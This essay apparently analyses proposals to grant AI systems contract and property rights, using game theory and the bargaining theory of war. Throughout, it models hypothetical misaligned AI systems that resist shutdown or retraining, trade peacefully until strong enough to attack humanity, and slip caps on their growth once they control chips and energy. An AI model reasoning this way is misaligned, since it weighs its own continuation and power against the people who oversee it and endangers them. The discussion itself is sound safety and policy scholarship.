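Companies and their customers want different things, yet they trade every day, partly because a court will penalise whoever breaks a contract. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving capable AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. They expect these rights to make trade worth more to an AI system than attacking humanity, though they do not expect a court to stop such an attack.

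Their argument concerns systems that can plan ahead, have goals that conflict with human ones, and are strong enough to have some chance of winning a fight. The systems must respond to incentives for the argument to apply, but they need not be conscious.

### The default game

Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with 80% overlap, so the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. Either would keep the system from achieving its own goals, which gives it a reason to resist. Police and courts would take the owner's side, so the system also has a reason to disable anyone who might help the owner.

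Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, humans and AI. Attacking means trying to permanently disempower the other side. For humans, this includes shutting the AI system down or retraining it. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

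This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

Threats of punishment would not help, because a system that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose. A contract in which both sides promise not to attack would not help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

A right not to be switched off might seem the obvious remedy. Suppose humans still make the system work for them but have to treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The system then gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone.

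But this peace depends on the exact numbers. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the system more than 1,000 to stop it fighting, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone, and it would then attack them. Humans would also always be tempted to take the right back, because they lose whatever the system gains from it.

### Small contracts

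Trade can make both sides better off. For example, humans might let an AI system use some of their computing power for its own purposes, and in return it might design a vaccine.

Without a court, such an exchange would be a prisoner's dilemma too. In Salib and Goldstein's version, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side. If only one side cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. A court that makes the cheat pay the agreed price and some legal costs reduces the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word. The courts would survive a breach of a contract this small, so they could enforce it.

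The other two rights make the contracts worth having. If the system could not own property, its maker could confiscate whatever it earned, and if it could not sue, people could force bad terms on it by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, because these could quickly change the balance of power or hide it. They take no firm position on political rights.

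In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan (2025) asks whether reputation could serve the same purpose without new laws. Salib answers that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that a large economy needs commitments between strangers. He adds that a company can now legally take any money its AI system holds, which limits how much the system could gain from a good reputation.

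Each side gains only 3 from a single exchange, but the two can keep trading, while a successful attack leaves nobody to trade with. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would get by being the only one to attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade is then each side's best option.

### How patient the parties must be

This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean trade needs more rounds to come out ahead. That is true only if both sides are very patient. With a discount factor of d, endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − d) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994.

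| Discount factor per round | Value today of endless trade | Rounds needed to pass 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Unlimited | 1,667 |
| **0.9999** | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| **0.9995** | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| **0.9994** | 5,000 | Never |
| **0.999** | 3,000 | Never |

How much patience 0.9994 requires depends on how long a round lasts. Salib told Filan to imagine the two sides deciding every day whether to trade or fight. With daily rounds, they need to value a gain a year from now at about 80% of the same gain today, and the 1,667 rounds take about four and a half years. With yearly rounds, they would need to value next year's gain at 99.94% of this year's, and the rounds would take 1,667 years.

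The discount factor also reflects the chance that trade continues, so if a system believed it had a one-in-four chance of losing its rights each year, its discount factor would be too low even with daily trade.

The payoffs are only illustrations, so the general condition matters more than the figure of 0.9994. The gain from each round divided by what an attack would bring must be larger than 1 − d, where d is the discount factor. If each round brought 30 instead of 3, a discount factor just above 0.994 would be enough.

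The model understates the payoff from trading in one respect. Salib and Goldstein leave out the 3,000 that each side gets in the default game from using its own resources in peace. If each side keeps its 3,000, trade has to add only 2,000 to match the payoff from attacking. That takes 667 rounds without discounting, or a discount factor above 0.9985.

### What an attacker keeps

The game also assumes that an attacker finishes with a total of 5,000 however much it has already earned, and this assumption favors trade much more. A system that had earned 5,001 by trading through round 1,667 would therefore lose by attacking. In reality, it would probably keep most of its earnings. If it kept all of them, attacking at that point would bring its total to 10,001.

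A system in that position has to compare the 5,000 with what it can still earn. Its past earnings are irrelevant, so a long record of peaceful trade does not reduce its incentive to attack.

The article's appendix shows how much depends on this rule, using a three-round game. Each party earns 4 per round of honest trade, a lone attacker finishes with a total of 10, and two attackers finish with 2 each. Three rounds of trade bring 12, so trading to the end is an equilibrium. But if attackers kept their earlier earnings, a party with 8 after two rounds could attack in the third and finish with 18. Both sides would therefore attack in the last round and get 2 each from it. Expecting that, each would attack in the second round, because 10 at once is more than 4 from trade plus 2 from the final fight. The same reasoning would lead them to attack in the first.

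Salib and Goldstein write elsewhere that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. This is true when attackers keep their earnings, but not in Salib and Goldstein's own three-round game. Salib accepted in the interview that if both sides could predict that trade would soon stop being worthwhile, they would probably fight now. He said it was important that the end of trade not be obvious. Filan pointed out that this awkwardly implies people should perhaps avoid finding out when trade will end. Salib still thought it better on the whole to know, because people could use the knowledge to shape what happens.

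The model also lets trade create new wealth indefinitely, while a conqueror gets a fixed sum. Salib and Goldstein reason that a war kills the trading partner and so ends the gains from trade. But the winner could put the loser's land and computers to work. If these brought in 2 a round on top of the 5,000, trade that yields 3 a round would need more than 5,000 rounds to overtake conquest. If they brought in 3 a round, trade would never overtake it.

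Growth therefore favours peace only if it depends on the other party. The authors cite Jha's study of Indian ports as evidence that trade reduces violence, but the Muslim traders there provided a service their neighbours could neither seize nor copy.

### Choosing between two equilibria

Mutual attack is an equilibrium even if trade is worth more than 5,000, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and call the game a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to.

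The paper does not calculate how sure each side must be that the other will trade. If peaceful trade is worth V, trading is the better choice when the chance that the other side will also trade is above 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Value of peaceful trade | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|
| **5,001** | 99.9% |
| **6,000** | 50% |
| **10,000** | 17% |
| **50,000** | 2% |

At 1,667 rounds, when trade first becomes worth more than attack, each side would have to be almost certain that the other will cooperate before cooperating itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that rational players would choose cooperation because it is risk-dominant, which in a game like this means that a player needs less than 50% confidence that the other will cooperate. Cooperation meets that condition only if trade is worth more than 6,000. In the three-round game, the required confidence is exactly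 50%, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, although Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation is.

They do agree that the two sides may need help to coordinate, especially if the payoffs are close or either side doubts that the other is rational. Law could provide that help. At present, judges, police officers and companies would treat an AI system as property, even if many of them could see the benefits of trading with it. Changing the law would give them all a new rule to follow and show AI systems that humans intended to trade.

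Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous. Humans could force weak systems to work without pay, so paying them would be a costly signal of peaceful intent, because people who planned to destroy the systems would be less likely to pay.

A later government could still take the rights away. The authors compare AI systems to foreign companies, which cannot vote but seldom face ruinous taxes, because such taxes would drive away useful trade. The same incentive would protect AI systems as long as humans gain from dealing with them. Granting the rights would signal human intentions to AI systems, but humans would learn little about a system's intentions from its willingness to trade, because a system that planned to attack later would have the same reason to trade now.

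### Which AI systems the rights could restrain

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three levels of power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, so giving them rights would make little difference to safety. High-power systems could defeat humanity with almost no losses, so giving them rights would not make humans safer either. If these systems come first, Salib and Goldstein write, "we are dead either way." The proposal is meant for moderate-power systems, which might win a war against humans but would risk heavy losses.

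They also concede that the rights would not make humans safer if people had nothing left to offer, because a system's best move would then be to seize human resources immediately. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a similar limit in a different game, in which humans either trust an AI system or strike first. If the system expects at least as much from confrontation as from peace, conflict is the only equilibrium.

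The authors expect the middle category to be very wide. They describe a high-power system as one that would win so quickly that people could not destroy their own resources first, or one with so much time, energy and computing power that it had no use for human help. But a system could prefer war well before it met either condition, because cheaper weapons can make an attack the better choice while trade is still very valuable.

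It is uncertain how long people will have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think people may remain better than AI at some tasks for longer than many expect. Their main example is handling physical objects, such as folding laundry, which they support with a 2022 news report about a laundry-folding robot and a January 2024 one about a Tesla demonstration. These reports are too old to show what robots can do in late 2026, and Salib and Goldstein do not expect the advantage to last very long anyway.

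Their other examples are also dated. The studies they cite of AI models failing at simple tasks are from 2024 and early 2025 and tested models that have since been replaced. In the article, which went to press in 2026, they put the longest tasks AI systems could complete at less than a day of human work. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They already expected AI to lead in digital work, so this does not refute their argument, but their case for lasting human superiority now rests largely on physical tasks, where their evidence is weakest.

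They rely more on comparative advantage, which could keep people employed even if AI were better at everything. They imagine a system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power on primes. This works if the system is short of chips, which people do not need to live, but not if it is short of energy, which they do need. Salib also agreed with Filan that wages could fall below what people need to survive, and that a job might be so hard to explain to a human that hiring one would not be worthwhile.

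### Mohseni's objection

Mohseni (2026) raises a formal objection in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Mohseni's standard requires peace and also that people end up better off than they were before AI. An AI system that does not care about people will give up no more for their help than it would lose without that help.

Suppose people need a tenth of all resources, both to keep working and to live as well as they did before AI. An AI system that controlled everything would produce 100 units with human help and 80 without it. If it leaves people their tenth, it can produce 90 units with the rest, which is still more than 80. If it could produce 95 units without human help, it would produce more alone, and no deal could give people what they need.

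In Mohseni's model, making the system a thousand times more capable does not change this, because it multiplies both the 90 and the 95 by the same factor. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with humans can become more valuable as a system becomes more powerful. They may be right, but what the system could make without humans may grow just as fast.

A large number of contracts would not necessarily help either. In the same model, if an AI system can buy the same service from any of several identical groups of people, the groups bid against each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. The AI system then keeps nearly all the gains from trade, and the people it hires could be worse off than before AI, even though every contract was voluntary.

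Mohseni replies to Salib and Goldstein that rights can support repeated trade only while an AI system gains more from trading than from breaking the agreement, and that the gains from trade disappear once the system no longer depends on people. Courts could still restrain the system by penalizing breaches, but the penalties would have to stay large compared with what it could produce. If another AI enforced the law, people would depend on whether that AI cared about them.

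This argument assumes that AI systems will need people less and less as they become more capable, and Mohseni says clearly that the model does not prove this. If new kinds of useful human work kept appearing, AI systems might always depend on people. An AI system with limited wants might also have no reason to take what people own, even if it did not need people.

### Whether property would make AI systems more dangerous

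An AI system that can keep its earnings can spend them on computing power, weapons or political influence. It might trade peacefully until it is strong enough to win easily, and then attack. When Filan asked how much to worry that trade would strengthen AI systems in this way, Salib answered "medium worried".

Salib and Goldstein reply that the rights could increase the danger only if a moderate-power system used them to become a high-power one. They argue that such a system would attack if it had no rights, so at worst the rights would delay the war. They admit the delay could be harmful, since people might have won the earlier war and then stopped building such systems.

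The reply is convincing only if war is nearly certain without rights. Suppose people would win half the wars fought now and none fought later. If war is certain without rights, people have a 50% chance of losing, and granting rights helps as long as the chance of a later attack is below 50%. But if the chance of war without rights is only 40%, they have a 20% chance of losing, and the chance of a later attack must be below 20% for granting rights to help. The authors acknowledge that the default situation might not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which case war would be less certain than they assume.

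The proposal would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and it could require them to report how they use their computing power. A system with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. The fines would have to reflect how much a violation helped the system gain power, because violations would often do no immediate harm. Salib suggested to Filan that a system might have to accept rules that slowed AI progress to receive and keep its rights. But these duties restrain a system only while someone can detect violations and collect the fines, which becomes harder as the system grows more capable.

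Some experts worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes handling this as human rights law handles conflicts between rights, by weighing one against another and following due process. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares this to how hate-speech laws limit free speech, and adds that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without permanently harming it. A system would then have less reason to resist a shutdown, provided it expected a fair hearing and a good chance of being switched back on unchanged. If it expected the hearing to end in deletion, it would have as much reason to resist as it does now.

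Others would give AI systems more than Salib and Goldstein propose. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) builds on their work and suggests that AI systems that ask for autonomy could eventually own themselves, but admits that the idea looks risky and would probably be very unpopular. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving each system permanent ownership of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and of the computing resources it needs to exist. If nobody could ever take these away, courts would lose their most serious penalties and could threaten to take only the system's other property.

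*Against Coercion* argues that AI systems would stay loyal to an arrangement that gave them contract and property rights, partly because it would protect them from each other. The blogger guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that systems that rely on property law would also hesitate to expropriate humans, for fear of being next. That fear could restrain AI systems that were unsure which of them would be next. But they might be able to agree on a clear line between human owners and AI owners. Slaveholders drew such a line between themselves and the people they enslaved, and their own property often remained secure for generations.

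## Whether a bargain lasts when one side is growing stronger

If people expect an AI system to trade with them only until it can easily win a war, they have a reason to strike first, even if they have no quarrel with it today. States have long faced the same problem with rising rivals.

Widely used textbooks now explain war as a failure of bargaining, according to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025). Because war harms both sides, there is always some deal that both would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach one because they disagree about who would win. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. The standard account of this problem is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

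### An example with two periods

Suppose a rising side and a declining side divide 100 in each of two periods, and nobody can enforce a promise between them. War destroys a tenth of what is at stake, and the winner takes the rest. A war in the first period decides who gets the 100 from both periods, so it leaves the winner 180. A war in the second period decides only that period and leaves 90.

In the second period, the declining side would win only 20% of the time, so fighting would be worth 18 to it. The rising side has no reason to give it more than that, whatever it promised earlier. In the first period, the rising side can hand over at most 100, so peace is worth at most 118 to the declining side over the two periods.

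If the declining side would win 60% of the time now, an immediate war is worth 108 to it. Peace is possible because the rising side could match that by giving it 90 now and 18 later. The rising side would keep 92, compared with the 72 it could expect from war.

If the declining side has an 80% chance of winning, war is worth 144 to it, so it attacks. Both sides would do better if the declining side got 100 now and 50 later. It would then have 150, and the rising side would have 50 instead of the 36 it expects from war. But the declining side knows that when the second period came, the rising side would hand over 18 instead of 50.

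Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, and Fearon stresses that it need not also fear an attack. In his example of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have gained great leverage over the price of oil.

The figure of 18 assumes that the rising side sets the terms in the second period. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a condition that does not depend on who sets them. The rising side can secure 72 in the second period by fighting, so the declining side can get at most 28 in that period, however hard it bargains. That raises the most the declining side can get from peace to 128.

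| Declining side's chance of winning now | Value of war now | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 108 | Peace is possible |
| **70%** | 126 | Depends on who sets the terms later |
| **80%** | 144 | War |

In Powell's terms, war breaks out when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows by more than peace would save. At 80%, that amount grows from 36 now to 72 later, an increase of 36, while peace saves only 20.

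Much smaller shifts can cause war if the bargaining goes on indefinitely, because the rising side can hand over only one period's income before it grows stronger, but its new strength affects every later division. If both sides are very patient and war destroys a fraction L of everything, a single shift in the chance of winning leads to war if it is larger than L/(1 − L). This threshold is 11 percentage points when war destroys a tenth and 25 when it destroys a fifth, and when war destroys half, no shift is large enough to cause it.

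### Evidence from history and the laboratory

German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise not to use its future strength to push Austria-Hungary out of the Balkans, but Fearon considers such a promise too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. He thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

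The political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. But a list of famous rivalries may leave out shifts that happened peacefully. Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) point out in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* that rapid shifts often remain peaceful, contrary to what bargaining theory predicts.

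*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) reports that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict in the laboratory, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. Tingley found that bargaining broke down more often when the future mattered more, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a longer future makes cooperation easier.

In the experiment in *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising player made offers that a declining player could accept or answer by fighting. Declining players fought less when the coming shift in power was smaller or when the rising player could commit in advance to its later offer. In theory, war is certain in some versions of the game and peace is certain in others, but the differences observed were much less sharp. Letting the players exchange messages or meet repeatedly also reduced fighting. Fighting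 almost disappeared when it was very costly and the first offer was generous enough.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the two-period example, the winner takes everything permanently. But a defeated rival may recover, and the victor then faces the same problem again, so an early war is less attractive than the example suggests.

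### When trade changes the balance of power

Trade can make the problem worse, because either side can spend its gains on weapons. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models two countries that may later come into conflict. In the first period, each divides its income among consumption, savings and arms. If conflict breaks out in the second period, they divide their combined savings according to their arms. Otherwise, each keeps its own savings.

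As the paradox of power suggests, the smaller country saves a smaller share of its income than the larger one and spends a larger share on arms. Trade raises both countries' incomes, but the smaller one's by a larger percentage, so it also narrows the gap in arms.

The larger country refuses to trade if its rival is small enough, because trade would gain it almost nothing and leave its rival better armed. The table applies the model to a case with a 90% chance of conflict, a decisiveness of 1, no discounting, and an elasticity of substitution of 4, which means that each country's goods are a fairly good substitute for the other's.

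| Resources of larger and smaller country | Larger country's income gain from trade | Smaller country's income gain from trade | Larger country's share in a conflict, without trade | Larger country's share in a conflict, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80 and 20** | 11% | 56% | 63% | 59% |
| **90 and 10** | 6% | 84% | 73% | 67% |
| **95 and 5** | 4% | 116% | 80% | 73% |

The larger country does better with trade in the first case, is almost indifferent in the second, and does better without trade in the third. It is generally more willing to trade when conflict is less likely or when its rival's goods are harder to replace. If the smaller country could promise not to spend its gains on weapons, the two could trade safely in all three cases.

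The United States cut its trade with Japan by more than half between 1939 and 1941, before the two countries went to war. It could do without the trade much more easily than Japan, which imported 90% of its petroleum between 1937 and 1940, about two-thirds of it from the United States. Britain kept trading with Germany until the First World War began, although it had been preparing for a possible war since 1912. Its government thought the trade was too valuable to give up. Garfinkel and colleagues present these cases as illustrations of the model, not as proof.

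An embargo meant to weaken a rival before a war can also provoke that war. If the rival weakens quickly, it has a reason to attack before its supplies run out. Garfinkel and colleagues find that a larger country that prefers an embargo to free trade tends to prefer a blockade to either, because a smaller rival under embargo can still trade with other countries, while a blockade cuts it off from everyone. Their model assumes that a blockade costs no more than an embargo.

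The model treats the chance of conflict as fixed, so it leaves out any effect trade has in preventing war. It is still relevant to the worry that contract and property rights would let AI systems grow stronger by trading. People expect to gain a great deal from AI, which makes their position more like Britain's than America's. But in the model the smaller country only narrows the gap, while an AI system might overtake its trading partners.

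### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies these ideas to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with human ones. He accepts that both sides would usually do better by bargaining, but expects bargaining to fail more easily than it does between states.

One reason a bargain may break down is that the two sides may disagree about who would win a war. Test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and there have been no wars between humans and AI to learn from. The two sides are also vulnerable to different weapons, since biological weapons would not harm computers. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out the systems' plans, so they have limited insight into how a system would fight.

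Goldstein doubts that people and an AI system would agree on the odds of winning a war, though they could agree even if both were equally uncertain. They may analyse evidence differently, and many people may assume that AI can never be more than a docile tool. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, people who were certain of winning could not reach a settlement with a system that put its own chances above 25%.

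The second reason is that AI is growing stronger. Goldstein points to steady improvement as developers use more data and computing power, sudden jumps in ability, and AI systems that help build better ones. AI already does the last of these. By late 2026, it wrote most of the leading companies' code and did a growing share of their research. Humanity's relative power is therefore declining, which gives it a reason to act while it can still win. An AI system that expected humanity to act might attack first.

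Carrying out some bargains would itself shift power between the parties. An AI system would become weaker in every later dispute if it accepted an off-switch, and stronger if people let it improve itself. States have faced the same difficulty over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where the side that gives up the high ground is less able to resist the next demand.

Goldstein thinks sudden jumps are especially dangerous. He cites a later result of Fearon's that rational parties can avoid war over such territory if each small concession changes the odds only slightly. Powell shows that a jump in the odds can cause war, but if war destroys a fixed fraction L of everything, the jump has to be fairly large. The threshold is again L/(1 − L), or 11 percentage points when war destroys a tenth. A sudden improvement on a test may change the odds of winning a war by much less. Goldstein's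 point about measurement applies here, because nobody knows how to convert test results into odds of winning.

His third concern is that a war would be hard to limit. Human armies often spare cities and civilians because each side has its own to protect, and borders and coastlines serve as focal points, obvious places for both sides to stop. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

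Goldstein represents this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore limits its attacks only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Without focal points, neither side may have much reason to expect the other to limit its attacks.

Like the proposal for AI rights, Goldstein's argument does not cover systems that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. He considers the range of power below that level wide, but if AI improves as quickly as he fears, it may pass through that range quickly. Fast growth makes the commitment problem worse and also shortens the period in which bargaining could help.

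### Whether humanity and AI are single parties

Goldstein's argument treats humanity and AI as two sides, although each may be divided. He replies that AI systems would not need a government to fight a war. They could pool money, organise strikes or wage a guerrilla campaign, and a single very capable system might be enough. A united AI side is therefore possible, but systems with different goals might compete with each other, and some might side with people.

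Humanity is not united either. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states and warns that one may attack another to stop it from developing superintelligence first. Here the rising party is one country with its AI systems, and the declining party is another country.

Divisions within one side can change its choices even when everyone understands the odds. Powell gives a model in which leaders choose war because victory would help them stay in power. Suppose peace is worth 60 to a country and war is worth 50 on average, counting the chance of defeat. Its leaders get 70% of that value if they stay in power and 30% if they don't. Peace gives them an even chance of staying, while victory raises that chance to 90%. The leaders can expect 30 from peace and 33 from war, so they fight even though war leaves the country worse off on average.

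Leaders could also keep a peace that is bad for their side. A company that profits from a more capable AI system may keep improving it even if most people would rather stop. Disunity among humans therefore makes a joint attack on AI less likely, but it also makes AI harder to slow down. This matters because people build AI and could limit its growth without fighting it, if they could agree to. Declining states usually lack that option with a rising rival.

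### Slowing or capping the shift

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states do not avoid preventive wars by limiting their own future strength. States do sometimes limit their strength, for example by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. In his model, shifts in power never lead to war if the parties know each other's strength and can negotiate over what determines it.

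A cap on the rising side's growth would make peace possible in the two-period example. Suppose the declining side has an 80% chance of winning now, and the cap lets that chance fall only to 50%. War in the second period is then worth 45 to the declining side. It can get up to 145 from peace, slightly more than the 144 it expects from war now. The rising side also gains, because it can keep 56 under such a deal instead of the 36 it expects from war.

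Slower growth can also help a bargain last, but the timing of that growth matters. If a third period adds another 100 to divide, a war in the first period leaves 270 and is worth 216 to the declining side.

| Declining side's chance of winning in each period | Most that peace can offer it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **80%, 20%, 20%** | 136 | War |
| **80%, 50%, 20%** | 190 | War |
| **80%, 65%, 20%** | 217 | Peace is possible |

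In all three cases, the chance falls from 80% to 20%. Peace is possible only in the last case, where most of the fall comes late. There, the declining side is still strong enough in the second period to insist on a large share, and less remains to divide by the time it becomes weak.

Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving themselves or each other. While people control the chips and electricity, these limits require the continuing consent of companies and governments, but not of the AI systems. Once a system can obtain chips and electricity for itself, the limits last only as long as the system accepts them.

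A threat from the declining side can make a cap on the rising side's power more durable. In the model of Frendem and colleagues, a grand bargain backed by such a threat can keep rapid shifts in power peaceful. A cap helps to enforce itself if it keeps the declining side strong enough to carry out its threat, but it fails if the rising side can secretly grow too strong to punish.

### Verification

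Inspections can reveal such growth while there is still time to respond. For AI, Goldstein proposes better tests of military abilities, research into how systems reach their decisions, and war games. These would also make the two sides less likely to disagree about the odds. Outsiders may be able to measure the chips and electricity a system uses, but they usually need access to inspect its plans. A stronger party can withdraw that access later, so this kind of verification needs its continuing consent.

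Watching a rival and staying armed against it can also cost too much. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Powell shows that if two sides are very patient and deterrence costs more than fighting, at least one of them will prefer war. For example, if war would destroy 10 of every 100 units, at least one side will prefer it when the two together must spend more than 10 units a period on deterrence.

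AI systems may be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that two AI systems could each commit to a way of bargaining and let the other verify the commitment. If a rising system could bind itself to pay 50 in the second period and prove that it had done so, the commitment problem in the example would disappear, because the payment would no longer depend on the system's continued consent.

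But the proof would have to convince people, who may be unable to check it, and it would have to bind any successor the system built. Commitments can also cause fights, such as when one side locks in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%.

### Sharing power in institutions

Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems citizenship in democratic countries or founding a democratic AI state. He relies on research finding that democracies almost never fight each other. That research concerns human states, whose voters suffer when their country goes to war, and AI voters might have much less to fear from war.

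Shared institutions could also help by letting people keep a veto over important decisions, so that an AI system that grew stronger could not impose new terms by law. The veto might secure people the extra 26 they need in the second period of the example, on top of the 18 they could get by threatening to fight. But this remedy depends more than the others on continuing consent, because it works only while the stronger party obeys the institution or others can make it obey.

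Goldstein's proposals for limiting a war have the same weakness. He suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if that city were attacked. Either would give both sides a focal point, but would restrain a stronger party only if people could still inflict the losses they threatened.

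### Transfers made early

A rising side can avoid relying on promises by paying in advance. In the two-period example, the declining side needs 144 and can count on 18 in the second period, so it has to receive 126 in the first, when only 100 is available to divide. If the rising side can add the missing 26 from savings or a loan, it still does better than by fighting. The declining side then does not need the rising side's later consent, provided it can use the payment before the rising side can take it back.

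Transferring sources of strength can work even better, because it also reduces the shift in power. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which gave those rivals less reason to attack.

An AI system could make some transfers of this kind while people were still the stronger side, by giving them new medicines or better defences for their computers. It could not take back a cure that thousands of doctors knew how to make. Defences are less certain to last, because a system that kept improving might learn to break them. Land and money are even less secure, since a party strong enough to break its promises may also be strong enough to take back what it gave.

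## What a permanently weaker party can do to avoid being robbed

A party that is too weak to fight and has no prospect of catching up may not be able to change p, the attacker's chance of winning, but it can sometimes lower S, the value of what the attacker can seize, or raise g, the attacker's gain from trade. The villagers who dealt with armed caravans in west central Africa did both.

### Selling goods that do not exist yet

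Leeson reconstructs the villagers' methods from the reports of about 20 Europeans, many of them traders, who travelled around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers in the second half of the nineteenth century. The villages could not arm themselves, because the caravans controlled the supply of guns, and they could not protect themselves by refusing to trade. If a village was too large to rob, a caravan could fetch more men from the coast or rob a smaller one.

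The villagers could, however, decide how much to store. The table shows Leeson's game with illustrative numbers that preserve his ranking of the outcomes. The first number in each cell is the village's payoff, and the second is the caravan's.

| | Caravan stays home | Caravan trades on the spot | Caravan plunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Village keeps full stores** | 8, 10 | 12, 14 | −8, 20 |
| **Village keeps bare stores** | 5, 10 | 6, 4 | −5, 6 |

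In equilibrium, the village keeps its stores empty and the caravan stays home. The village gets 5 and the caravan gets 10, although trade from full stores would have given them 12 and 14.

Villagers dealing with a caravan strong enough to rob them can protect themselves by buying on credit. The caravan hands over cloth, tobacco and gin now, and the villagers promise to collect ivory, rubber or wax later. Until they do, there is little to steal, because the rubber is still in the forest and the ivory is still on the elephants. The caravan also cannot take back tobacco and gin that the villagers have already consumed.

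Trade on credit gives the village 12 and the caravan 14, but the caravan has to wait for its 14, which is worth only 14d today, where d is the caravan's discount factor. Staying home is worth 10, so the caravan prefers to trade if d is above 10/14, or about 0.71. A less patient caravan stays home, and the village isn't robbed in that case either.

The explorer Paul Pogge reported that traders waited months or even years for villagers to deliver the goods they owed. Villagers had a reason to delay, since keeping their stores low left less to steal, but caravans would not lend if the wait was too long. Suppose a caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 a year is considering lending goods worth 10 in return for goods worth 14 later. The repayment is worth about 10.2 to the caravan now if it is due in three years, but only about 9.2 if it is due in four, so the caravan would lend for three years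 but not for four.

Leeson's model probably makes repayment look too easy. A village that takes the cloth and collects nothing to repay it with loses whatever the caravan seizes in revenge, so Leeson concludes that the village will prefer to pay. But his payoffs leave out the work the village saves by not collecting, and a village with bare stores has little to seize. Creditors could also seize people, however. When one chief could not pay a trader known as Hassani of Dugumbe, Hassani took ten men and ten goats.

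A caravan collecting the rubber that villagers owed it might also rob them of everything else. Leeson (2005), in *Self-enforcing arrangements in African political economy*, argues that repayment in instalments discouraged this, because the caravan needed the villagers to stay healthy enough to produce the next instalment. He also argues that caravans protected their debtors from other caravans, but his example is weak because it has little to do with protecting villagers. Traders from Bihe, in the Angolan interior, had three caravans from Garenganze plundered because they thought Garenganze's ruler had cheated them.

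### Tribute as a charge for risk

Credit did not protect wealth in people or livestock, because a caravan could march both away. Suppose plundering a village with many cattle and slaves is worth 12 to a caravan. Caravans with a discount factor above 12/14, or about 0.86, still prefer to trade. The rest plunder, including some that would have traded with a poorer village and some that would have stayed home.

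Villages like this often demanded tribute before they would trade. Leeson interprets the tribute as a risk premium, a charge on safe customers that helps cover the losses from dangerous ones. Patient caravans paid it, unlike raiders, because the village could otherwise refuse to trade with them on credit, and they could not seize rubber that nobody had gathered yet.

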